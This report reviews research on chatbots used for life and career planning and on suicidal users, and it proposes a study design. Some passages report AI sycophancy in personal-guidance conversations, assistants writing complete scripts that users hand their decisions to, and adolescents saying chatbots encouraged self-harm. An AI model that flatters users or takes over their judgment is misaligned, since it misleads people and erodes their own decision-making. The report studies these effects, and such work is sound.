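Praise did not explain the trial's results. Users who received more praise reported more career doubt, but they had been more doubtful to begin with, and the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that initial doubt. But every user received some praise, so the records can't show what would have happened without it.

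Users also did most of the thinking themselves. The researchers found only two chatbot messages containing long, unprompted advice, and users almost never copied the chatbot's wording. The trial therefore compared two ways of prompting people to do their own planning. It provides no evidence about assistants that write the whole plan, as the model did in the experiment with AI-written goals.

When users talked about their own past in the first exercise, 14.6% of their messages contained insights, meaning conclusions about themselves drawn from experience. The share was only 2.8% during planning. If the same holds for the office worker considering nursing, she may learn more about herself by recalling the winter she cared for her grandfather than by arranging application deadlines.

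### Asking again for a decision

One user wanted a better-paid job. The chatbot asked whether seeking advice or applying widely would work better, and the user preferred to combine them. The chatbot praised this answer and asked which the user would realistically try first. The user guessed they would start by seeking advice, maybe next week.

The chatbot asked each person in the larger study for a decision about ten times over the four days, and nearly half of these requests came with praise. People answered 1,145 of the requests, but 15.3% of the answers were not decisions. The chatbot then almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment. Those commitments sounded less certain than any others, averaging 3.82 on a five-point scale, compared with more than 4.3 for other decisions.

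After adjustment for age, gender and initial doubt, people who received one standard deviation more requests for a decision reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more career doubt at the end (95% interval 0.14 to 0.36). The link remained after further adjustment for how much people wrote and how long they spent. The journal included prompts for the same decisions, but each appeared only once, and vague answers went unchallenged. Nepal and colleagues therefore consider pressure to decide the best-supported explanation for the extra doubt.

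But this was the only one of 32 associations to survive correction for multiple testing, and it is based on 107 people. The requests were also not randomly assigned. The chatbot asked undecided people more often because they were undecided, and they may well have ended up more doubtful anyway. Adjusting for initial doubt only partly solves this problem. The link was also weaker when the analysis left out the planning exercise (0.13), and it was not statistically significant in the smaller study (0.10).

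The association is with the total number of requests. The number of repeated requests, a more direct measure of pressure, had a weaker link with doubt that was not statistically significant (0.12). Pressure also poorly explains the chatbot users' lower commitment, because people who received more requests were, if anything, slightly more committed. Soh and colleagues suggest that people feel more ownership of reflections they write alone. That could apply however often the chatbot asked for a decision, but the trial did not test it.

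An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning some users to a chatbot that accepts "I'm not sure" as an answer. Until someone runs one, it seems sensible to let the office worker end a conversation undecided between nursing and her current job.

### How often people ask what to do with their lives

Participants in the trial discussed assigned topics, whereas records of ordinary use show what people bring up by themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI study found people using the consumer versions of ChatGPT mainly for personal and exploratory purposes, while Anthropic found that people used Claude mainly for work-related tasks. But most published categories are too broad to isolate life planning; "personal" use, for example, could include asking for a dinner recipe as well as planning a career change.

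A later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, comes closer. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier found about 38,000 of these, or 6%, in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, with questions such as "Should I…?" It excluded requests for general information.

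The University of Michigan reports that the most common subjects were health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Career guidance made up about 1.5% of all the filtered conversations.

The share of conversations that seek personal guidance does not measure how many involve life planning. A person who asks whether to see a doctor about a rash is seeking guidance but not planning a life. Planning a life also doesn't always involve asking what to do, as when someone who has chosen nursing wants a five-year timetable. Anthropic has warned that a category such as "coaching" can range from career advice to deep philosophical discussion.

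The share of people who ever seek such guidance is probably much higher than 6%. The office worker might use Claude for spreadsheets every day and ask about nursing once a month, so a single conversation sampled from hers would probably be about spreadsheets. The figures also do not transfer easily to ChatGPT, since people use the two products for different things.

Anthropic also checked these conversations for sycophancy, such as praising an idea more than it deserved or giving in when the user disagreed. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Nepal and colleagues counted all praise, deserved or not, so the 9% is not evidence that Claude flattered people less than Soh and colleagues' chatbot did.

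### Conversations in which users hand over judgment

A person can ask for guidance and still make up her own mind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those in which users might be giving up their own judgment. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers or her actions conflict with her values.

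The researchers could rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Anthropic, whose researchers co-wrote the study, gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job. An assistant might mislead her about her suitability for other work, lead her to put pay and titles above the creative work she cares about, or write a cover letter that she sends unchanged even though it leaves out her real motives.

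Claude Opus 4.5 rated each potentially relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. The table gives the rates across the whole sample.

| What is at risk | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
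| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For life planning, the moderate cases in the last row may matter most. These users handed over some significant decisions, often by asking what they should do, but kept control of their lives in general. In moderate and severe cases, the most common pattern was Claude writing a complete script, such as a message to a partner or an answer for a job interview. Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers.

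The rates for severe cases are rough estimates. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Moderate cases of handing over actions were about 50 times as common as severe ones, so if the model rated one moderate case in 100 as severe, about half of the cases it called severe would be mistakes.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment according to the paper, or 9.5% according to Anthropic's summary. The rate for education and careers was below 1%, which is only mildly reassuring about career planning. That category featured in about 38% of all conversations and presumably includes a lot of homework, so the average could hide a high rate among people choosing a career.

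Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Exchanges with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own, partly because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave favourable ratings.

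People who rate conversations are not typical users, and their ratings don't show how much they would have liked a different answer. Still, a company that trained an assistant to earn immediate approval could end up rewarding it for making users' decisions for them. The office worker might give a thumbs up tonight when the assistant confidently tells her to apply for nursing, then wish in March that she had thought about it longer.

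The potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause, which might be a change in who gave ratings or in how willing people were to discuss personal problems.

A person can hand over a decision without losing the ability to make it. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person's beliefs, judgments and actions rather than to their underlying capacities. They don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering if the person can live by their values without it, as when someone with GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. Losing the ability to imagine one's future is harder to dismiss this way, because imagining it is one way people find out what they want.

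### Dependence after a month of daily use

The best experimental evidence on dependence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. A personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for.

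The study measured emotional dependence with questions about needing the chatbot and feeling distressed without it. After adjustment for daily use, people assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics (coefficient −0.06), but slightly lonelier (0.03). Among people who talked for longer each day, these differences faded, and impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence.

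Participants who spent more time with the chatbot also tended to be more dependent on it (0.10), to be lonelier and to have less contact with other people. But participants decided how long to talk, and someone who already felt a need for the chatbot would probably have talked longer. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they may have missed some early changes. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month of ChatGPT made people more dependent than they would otherwise have been.

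Life planning doesn't clearly belong to either kind of assigned topic, because its subject is personal but the requests are often practical. Fang and colleagues associate the most dependent users with long, unemotional conversations, including requests for advice and ideas. They suggest that these users may come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and lose confidence in their own, but they did not test this or whether people could plan or make decisions alone.

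Sharma and colleagues found mild signs of reliance, such as habitual checking, in about one in 150 conversations from ordinary use. About one in 2,500 showed severe signs, such as a user who felt unable to get through the day without Claude. They also found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, including some with suicidal users.

### Who proposed what, and what happens after logging off

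A complete conversation record can show who first mentioned a goal, who changed it and how much the user contributed before asking for help. If the office worker's first message mentions nursing and the assistant then suggests a part-time biology course, the record shows who introduced each idea into the conversation. It also shows whether she questioned the course or replied "perfect" and asked for the next step. Researchers could turn these observations into measures for everyday use.

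The record can't show where an idea came from before the conversation. She may have got the idea of nursing from her sister, or from a chat with another assistant. The record also can't show whether she would have thought of the biology course herself later. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison group like the one Soh and colleagues had.

What people write during a conversation can also be a poor guide to how they feel later. In the larger career study, users sounded more certain by the end of a typical session, with the average rising from 4.11 to 4.32 out of 5. From the transcripts alone, the chatbot would have seemed to help people settle on a plan, but the questionnaires showed that its users ended the study slightly more doubtful than the journal writers.

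Sharma and colleagues had no such questionnaires and analysed each conversation separately. If a user sent a message Claude had written and regretted it a week later, the researchers could see the regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. They therefore consider their estimates of actual disempowerment to be minimums.

Conversation records do not show what a person imagines after she logs off. The office worker might lie awake picturing a night on the ward in detail, or she might never think of it again because she has a timetable, and her next conversation could look the same either way. Wider access to company data would help only if researchers could link a person's conversations to a later test. In a 2026 pilot described in Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Anthropic gave three outside research groups aggregate findings from about 250,000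 conversations each. Sharing only aggregate findings protects users' privacy but does not allow that link.

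## People at risk of suicide who use chatbots

A chatbot that helps people picture their future could matter most to someone who sees no future for themselves. Trials provide little direct evidence on whether it would help, because researchers have mostly measured depression rather than hopelessness and have excluded many of the people at highest risk of suicide.

### Trials of chatbots for depression

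The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth team built by training a language model on mental health dialogues selected by experts. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults access to Therabot for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list. The participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder.

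National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the Therabot trial, gives the results on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in symptoms among people with depression, but that figure includes any improvement they would have made without Therabot. People on the waiting list improved 43% as much as Therabot users after four weeks and 53% as much after eight.

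Staff also read Therabot's replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal ideation, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. A chatbot without this supervision might do worse. The researchers excluded people already in treatment for active suicidality, according to the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*.

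*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial that compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no chatbot over three weeks. It analysed data from 147 adults. The therapy chatbot asked users about their problem and what they hoped for, then guided them towards a solution or a small next step, which is close to the planning help described earlier in this report. The ChatGPT group talked about whatever was bothering them. PHQ-9 depression scores fell further with the therapy chatbot (d = 0.47) and with ChatGPT (d = 0.44) than with no chatbot. The two chatbots did not differ significantly, and neither had a significant effect on a second depression scale.

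Because the comparison group did nothing, some of the benefit could have come from setting aside time to think about a problem. Kuta and colleagues also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which some of 486 American undergraduates used a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks while the rest were on a waiting list. App users reported more positive feelings by the end (d = 0.33), but depression did not change significantly. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it. In a second trial, university students in distress used a conversational AI platform or attended face-to-face group therapy. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that anxiety was lower in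 the AI group after 12 weeks. Group therapy is a much tougher comparison than a waiting list, but students who are less anxious are not necessarily more hopeful.

Depression scores are a poor substitute for a measure of hopelessness in people at risk of suicide. One PHQ-9 item covers feeling down, depressed or hopeless, and another covers thoughts of being better off dead. Someone's total can fall because they sleep and eat better, while their answers to both items stay the same. In the pooled studies of suicide risk, hopelessness predicted death by suicide, but the severity of depressive symptoms did not. Neither Heinz and colleagues nor Kuta and colleagues reported hopelessness as a separate outcome.

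### Who gets into the trials

Researchers have good reasons to be careful about enrolling suicidal people, especially if half of them will spend weeks on a waiting list. But suicidal people can download chatbots outside a study, and excluding them from studies means that nobody learns whether a chatbot helps or harms them.

Trials probably include some suicidal people whose results nobody analyses separately. Cachia and colleagues cite a national survey in which 11% of American students said they had considered suicide in the past year. If their sample was typical, it included about 50 such students, only half of whom would have had the app. The researchers found no significant sign that the app's effects depended on students' initial mental health, but a large benefit or harm in such a small group could have gone undetected.

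A trial can include more people at risk. Jaroszewski, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues describe a trial of a smartphone treatment for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance. The trial accepted people with a history of suicidal thoughts, who made up about 40% of participants, and excluded only those who were actively suicidal or had been in the past month. The treatment was not a chatbot, but the trial's procedures for managing risk could guide a chatbot trial.

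### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so ABC7's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) put the number at about 1.2 million people a week.

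To measure this, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the conversations it was looking for, asked outside experts to review the definitions, and used an automated system to flag matches. The company warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method can greatly change the estimate. It also warns that a system sensitive enough to be useful will flag some people by mistake.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 users really show these signs. A system that detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else will flag about 150 people. That matches OpenAI's 0.15%, but nearly half of the people flagged don't show the signs, and 20 who do are missed. The true figure could be higher or lower than OpenAI's estimate.

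The estimate also leaves out people who are suicidal but never mention it to ChatGPT. It can't show whether ChatGPT makes anyone more or less suicidal, since people may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in despair. OpenAI's May 2026 safety update did not include a newer estimate. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a similar system that scans Claude conversations for signs of suicide risk, but does not give the share of users who show them.

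### How chatbots reply to someone in despair

Both companies test whether their models reply safely in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often the replies met each company's own standard. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so its scores do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: one clearly high-risk message | 97.2% | 98.6% |
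| Claude: longer conversations | 56% | 86% |
| Claude: continuing real conversations begun by older models | 36% | 91% |
| ChatGPT: difficult conversations | 77% | 91% |

The newer Claude model is Opus 4.5 and the newer ChatGPT model is a version of GPT-5 from October 2025. Both companies have released other models since. In these tests, the models had more trouble with longer conversations than with single messages, which matters because people rarely stop after one reply when they talk about their future. Even clinicians didn't always agree on what a good reply was. When OpenAI had them rate its models' answers, pairs of experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

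Signs of risk can also be spread over several conversations. Someone might write on Monday night that she sees no point in going on, then open a new chat on Tuesday and ask for a five-year career plan. The second request looks ordinary on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to another for a limited time. The company reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% in tests that spanned several conversations. It does not give the starting rate, so if the gain is relative, it could mean a rise from 40% to 56% or from 60% to 83%.

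The results may also depend on how researchers access a model. Anthropic ran its tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in its app, so users may get different replies. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots' replies in consumer apps with their replies through the interfaces that software developers use.

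*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the non-profit Common Sense Media in October 2026, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s after tests with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI disputes the test, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so most of the testing may have finished too early, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever triggered an alert.

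A chatbot's reply must at least be safe, but a safe reply may do nothing for a person's sense of the future. Suppose a man writes that he has nothing ahead of him. One chatbot expresses concern, asks whether he is safe and gives him a helpline number. Another does the same and also asks whether he usually sees anyone at the weekend. Both replies could pass the companies' tests, but the published scores don't show whether a chatbot helps people name reasons to live or events they look forward to.

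In *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4 to calm the user, build trust, find the source of the crisis, look for solutions and ask for a commitment to stay safe. None of these steps is specifically about imagining the future, though looking for solutions could lead to talk of next week as easily as it could stay on the problem. Twenty psychology professionals tried the chatbot and gave it average ratings of about 6 out of 7. The researchers conclude that it can provide effective treatment to large numbers of suicidal people, but they did not test it with anyone who was suicidal. Professionals playing a role can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but not whether it would give someone in crisis a reason to delay an attempt.

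### What users and families report

Some users of companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, say that a chatbot stopped them from thinking about suicide. These accounts may be true and are a good reason to run a trial, but surveys of current users are weak evidence that the apps prevent suicide.

Suppose 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts try a chatbot app and 200 still use it a year later. If 60 of the 200 credit it with stopping their suicidal thoughts, a survey of current users would find a rate of 30%, whatever happened to the 800 who left. Some of the 800 may have felt worse after using the app, and anyone who died could not be surveyed. Suicidal thoughts also come and go, so people may credit whatever they were doing when the thoughts eased.

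Reports of harm have similar weaknesses. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 13.0% said a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts and 14.7% said one had encouraged them to harm themselves. These answers depend on what the adolescents remembered and how they understood the question. Conversation records would help show what the chatbots wrote.

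KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm* mentions a family's lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a boy's death. A lawsuit does not establish that the chatbot caused the death, and even a settlement would not necessarily do so. Court records can still be valuable to researchers if they include whole conversations, which companies rarely publish.

A case NPR reported shows why a chatbot's reply might matter even if it causes no harm itself. In the autumn of 2024, Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and looking for a job after leaving her post as a health policy analyst. Her parents noticed she was anxious and sleeping badly, which her mother put down partly to "some anxiety about her future". According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Rottenberg confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her parents, her best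 friend or her therapist. She later died. Nobody can know whether, without a chatbot, she would have told someone or kept the thoughts entirely to herself.

### Supplying a hopeful scene or asking for one

The man who has lost his job and his flat and sleeps in his brother's spare room tells a chatbot that he can't imagine anything good ahead. The chatbot could write him a scene set two years from now, in which he has his own home and has become confident. If he can't form a hopeful picture of the future himself, waiting for him to do so may leave him without one.

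Some evidence supports giving a person at risk of suicide at least part of an imagined future. In an unpublished experiment that MacLeod and colleagues cite, cues seemed to help suicidal patients think of specific good events. The virtual-reality trial, which supplies more of the experience, has no published results.

But he may not believe the scene, or may not feel that it concerns him. In the experiment with AI-written goals, people who doubted themselves lost the most ownership of their goals. And if unattainable hopes help explain the repeat suicide attempts that O'Connor and colleagues recorded, promising this man that he will be confident could harm him later, even if it comforts him tonight. Both studies are indirect evidence, because neither tested a chatbot's scenes on suicidal people.

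A scene that feels wrong to him might also convince him that even the chatbot doesn't understand. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, found three who said their suicidal ideation had worsened after chatbot conversations in which they felt rejected or dismissed. The audit is far too small to show how common this is, and it can't show how the patients would have felt without the conversations. It does show that a chatbot's tone can matter to someone in this state.

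A cue, such as asking whether he will see his daughter this week, may be safer than a finished scene. If he says yes, the chatbot could ask what they might do and what she would tell him about school. He would supply the details, and the event is near enough to happen. The question would also address the shortage of near events that MacLeod and colleagues found. But questions carry a risk too, because if he answers that he is seeing nobody, the chatbot has helped him notice how empty his week is. No trial covered here has compared finished scenes with cues in suicidal people, so the evidence for preferring cues is indirect.

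### What other people can do

If a man at risk of suicide has nothing planned for the week, someone has to arrange something. His brother can drive him to see his daughter on Sunday, and a clinician can book an appointment for Thursday and call if he doesn't come. A chatbot can suggest these plans and help him write the message asking for them, but other people have to carry them out.

Clinicians also have treatments with better evidence behind them. In *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) describe safety planning, in which a patient and a professional write down the patient's warning signs, what helps, and whom to contact in a crisis, as one of the most effective ways to reduce suicidal behaviour. The quality of the plan depends heavily on the professional's training, so they built a chatbot for professionals to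 practise with. This use is lower-risk because a mistake by the chatbot reaches a trainee before it reaches a patient.

Moving from a chatbot to human help is the difficult step. When Anthropic's system detects possible risk, a banner in the Claude app offers country-specific services, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. But the user still has to make contact, and someone who expects nothing good from the future may not expect a call to help. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) examines a more active approach, in which a chatbot called Sona passes signs of suicide risk to clinicians.

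This requires enough staff. Therabot's staff could read every reply because the chatbot had only about a hundred users. At OpenAI, a tiny team that reviews disturbing messages cannot keep up with them, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Until researchers have tested chatbots properly with suicidal people, it seems wise for a chatbot to prioritize the next few days over the next five years, and to use those days to help the person reach someone who can be with them.

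## How the effect could be measured in everyday use

An AI company is well placed to measure how ordinary use of an assistant affects people's ability to imagine their own future. It can change how the assistant replies to some users and, with their permission, link their conversations to a test they later take alone. None of the studies covered here did both to study future thinking, but researchers already have most of the methods needed.

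### The quantity to estimate

The study should estimate a difference between two histories of use, at a stated delay. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues set out this idea in October 2026 in a framework they call Residual Human States. For groups of people, their formula is:

Δ(τ) = E[X_τ(Γ) − X_τ(Γᶜ)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Γ (gamma) | A history of using AI | Two weeks with an assistant that asks users to imagine a scene first |
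| Γᶜ | The history to compare it with | Two weeks with an assistant that writes the scene first |
| τ (tau) | The time since that history ended | Eleven weeks |
| X | The person's state | How well she imagines future events alone |
| E | The average over people | The average for everyone in the study |
| Δ (delta) | The effect of one history compared with the other | How many more episodic details people give after the first history |

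The comparison history can include AI, as it does here. The person's state can also have several parts, such as skill, judgement, reliance on AI and bias, and the same history can improve one part and worsen another. Researchers can't observe any of these parts directly, so they rely on test scores.

The delay matters because both groups keep changing after the study ends. Suppose both start with an average of 20 episodic details per imagined event.

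| Average episodic details | After two weeks | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asked first | 24 | 23 |
| Assistant wrote first | 21 | 22 |
| Difference (Δ) | 3 | 1 |

The difference shrinks by two details, but people whose assistant asked first lost only one. The other group gained one.

Something similar happened in an experiment by Corbett and Tangen that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed. Some people with false beliefs about psychology talked to an AI that corrected them, while others had a neutral conversation with one. Immediately afterwards, the corrected group's belief was 37 points lower than the neutral group's on a 100-point scale. Two months later, the gap had shrunk by 16 points, to 21. About 6 of those 16 points came from the corrected group's belief growing stronger again, and about 10 from the neutral group's belief weakening without any correction.

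A quicker test gives the same person two similar tasks, one with the assistant and one without. The gap between her results measures how much they depend on the assistant today, but it can't show whether the assistant has changed her own ability. A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean weaker ability. For example, one group might average 32 details with the assistant and 23 alone, while another averages 28 and 22. The first group has the larger gap but also does better alone. The test could still help a user see that an impressive scene produced with the assistant is weak evidence of her own ability.

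### A study inside an ordinary assistant

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends evaluating assistants for learning, work and life management by how well people perform after the support ends, how much they retain and whether they can use what they learned in a new situation. The following design applies these ideas to future thinking.

Researchers could recruit adults who already talk to an assistant about their future, since many users rarely do. Each participant would name four parts of their life that they expect to think about soon, such as work, home, friends and health. The researchers would pick two at random and invite the participant to discuss them with the assistant. Random selection matters because participants left to choose would probably discuss the parts they cared about most, which they might also imagine in the most detail.

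The researchers then randomly assign each participant to one of two versions of the assistant. When the office worker who is considering nursing asks what her life might look like, the ask-first version asks her to describe a particular day and then adds to her description. The draft-first version describes a day and then invites her to change it. She and the assistant both contribute in each version, so the main difference is who goes first. The two versions handle all her other requests the same way, and either will write a finished scene if she asks for one.

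After two weeks, everyone returns to the ordinary assistant. Participants take a short test alone at the start of the study, after two weeks and after three months. In each test, they have three minutes to describe a future event in each of the four parts of life. The cues could follow the recombination task, which combines a person, an object and a place from separate memories. Participants also describe a picture, to check whether they have simply become wordier.

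The main outcome would be the number of episodic details at three months in the two parts of life the participant was not asked to discuss with the assistant. In the other two, participants could score well by remembering what the assistant wrote. Some participants will discuss all four anyway, so the researchers should check the conversations and report how often this happened. They should also separately measure hopelessness, positive future thinking, follow-through and psychological ownership, which Chi and colleagues measured for goals.

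The researchers should keep everyone in their originally assigned group when comparing results, including people who skipped the assistant's questions. People who patiently answer questions may already be better at imagining, so leaving out the others could make the ask-first version look more effective than it is.

Having participants speak their answers would make it harder to paste in text from a chatbot, and paying everyone the same would remove one reason to try. Some people may still get help at home, so a smaller group could take the same test under supervision.

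This study would show which version leaves people better at imagining their futures unaided, but not whether either is better than having no assistant. That would require a third group of people, who might instead write in a journal about the same parts of their lives. Two weeks may also be too short for people to lose much practice. The company could keep the two versions running for all three months, but the final test then couldn't separate any lasting change from the effects of that week's conversations.

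### How many people the study needs

Effects on future thinking may be small. The ten-minute exercise that Goger and colleagues gave adolescents, for example, was followed by a gain of 0.20 standard deviations in episodic details. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.20² ≈ 393

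The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. If 70% of participants return after three months, the researchers need to recruit about 562 people per group, or 1,124 in total. Different assumptions would change these numbers considerably.

| Assumption | People who finish, per group | People recruited, per group |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 0.20 | 393 | 562 |
| Same, but first and last scores correlate at 0.6 and the analysis adjusts for the first | 252 | 360 |
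| Same as the first row, but 30% of people sidestep their version, which cuts the difference to 0.14 | 801 | 1,145 |

A return rate of 70% is plausible but not certain. About 71% of participants in the experiment with AI-written goals returned after only two weeks. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, 80% to 92% returned after two months, depending on the group.

Uneven dropout is a bigger problem than a small sample. If people who find imagining difficult get tired of the ask-first version and leave, those who remain will make it look better than it is. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by repeating their analysis many times, assuming that the missing people in one group had scored up to 30 points higher or lower than the data suggested. The gap between the corrected and neutral groups still shrank in every version. A study of future thinking could do the same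 with episodic details.

Researchers should also decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. If the groups had the same average, 393 people in each would give a 90% interval of about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction, which is narrow enough to rule out a difference of 0.20.

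### What the conversation records can add

The company could also calculate three measures from its records, without asking participants to do anything extra:

- The share of future events that the user mentioned first.
- The share of specific details in a scene that the user supplied.
- The share of planning conversations that the user began with a specific event of her own, and whether it rises over the months.

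Suppose the office worker first writes that she wants to train as a nurse. The assistant suggests shadowing a nurse for a day in March, but she decides to visit her friend Priya's ward next Tuesday instead. She and the assistant then fill in the details of the visit.

| What the conversation contains | Who mentioned it first | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Training as a nurse | User | General goal |
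| Shadowing a nurse in March | Assistant | Event |
| Visiting Priya's ward next Tuesday | User | Event |
| Arriving at seven | User | Detail of the visit |
| Priya waiting by the lift | User | Detail of the visit |
| Feeling in the way | User | Detail of the visit |
| A smell of disinfectant | Assistant | Detail of the visit |
| A phone ringing at the desk | Assistant | Detail of the visit |

She proposed one of the two events (50%) and three of the five details (60%). Her first message contained a goal but no event, so the conversation does not count as one she began with her own event. Language models could code thousands of conversations this way if researchers first checked the models' coding against that of human coders, as Nepal and colleagues did.

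Each measure can mislead. If the assistant asked a user whether she knew anyone who works on a ward, the visit prompted by that question would count as her contribution. If the assistant added 12 more details, her share would fall from 60% to 18%, although she had contributed as much as before. Researchers should therefore report the number of details she supplied as well as her share.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret. A user might begin with more detailed plans because she has learned that longer messages get better replies. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, she might write less because it has already stored details she gave earlier. And if people who rarely have plans of their own stop using the assistant, the average level of detail will rise even if nobody has changed.

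The ask-first version would also raise the user's share of details almost automatically, because it makes her go first. The records in the proposed study can therefore show whether the two versions worked as intended, but not whether people became better at imagining.

In their fraction experiment, Maier and colleagues recorded people's requests to the AI and later tested them without it. The records showed that notes on people's use of AI reduced requests for full answers, but the test was needed to show that people also scored higher on their own.

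### Scoring thousands of descriptions

If all 1,124 participants described four events in each of three tests, the study would produce about 13,500 descriptions. Scoring one by hand typically takes about ten minutes, so the whole set would take about 2,250 hours.

*Automated scoring of the autobiographical interview with natural language processing* describes a program that could do most of this scoring. A small language model estimates how much of each sentence is episodic, and the program adds up the episodic words. It counts words rather than details because the two are closely correlated (0.92 on average). For imagined future events, the program's episodic scores correlated with human counts at 0.67 for younger adults and 0.77 for older adults. It measured non-episodic content less well, especially for younger adults, for whom the correlation was only 0.33.

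In *Rich autobiographical memory recall benefits from both novelty and similarity*, Welch, Schelkun and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4 divide each description into pieces and classify them. Its counts of episodic details correlated with those of human raters at 0.71 across 657 descriptions. These descriptions were of past events, so the result may not hold for imagined ones. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4 and may agree more closely with human raters. Researchers could check this before starting the study.

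Imperfect scoring makes a real difference harder to detect. If automated scores correlate with human counts at 0.67, and the errors are unrelated to which assistant people used, a true difference of 0.20 will look like about 0.13. The study would then need about 875 people to finish in each group instead of 393. Averaging several descriptions per person should reduce the number needed, because some of the errors will cancel out.

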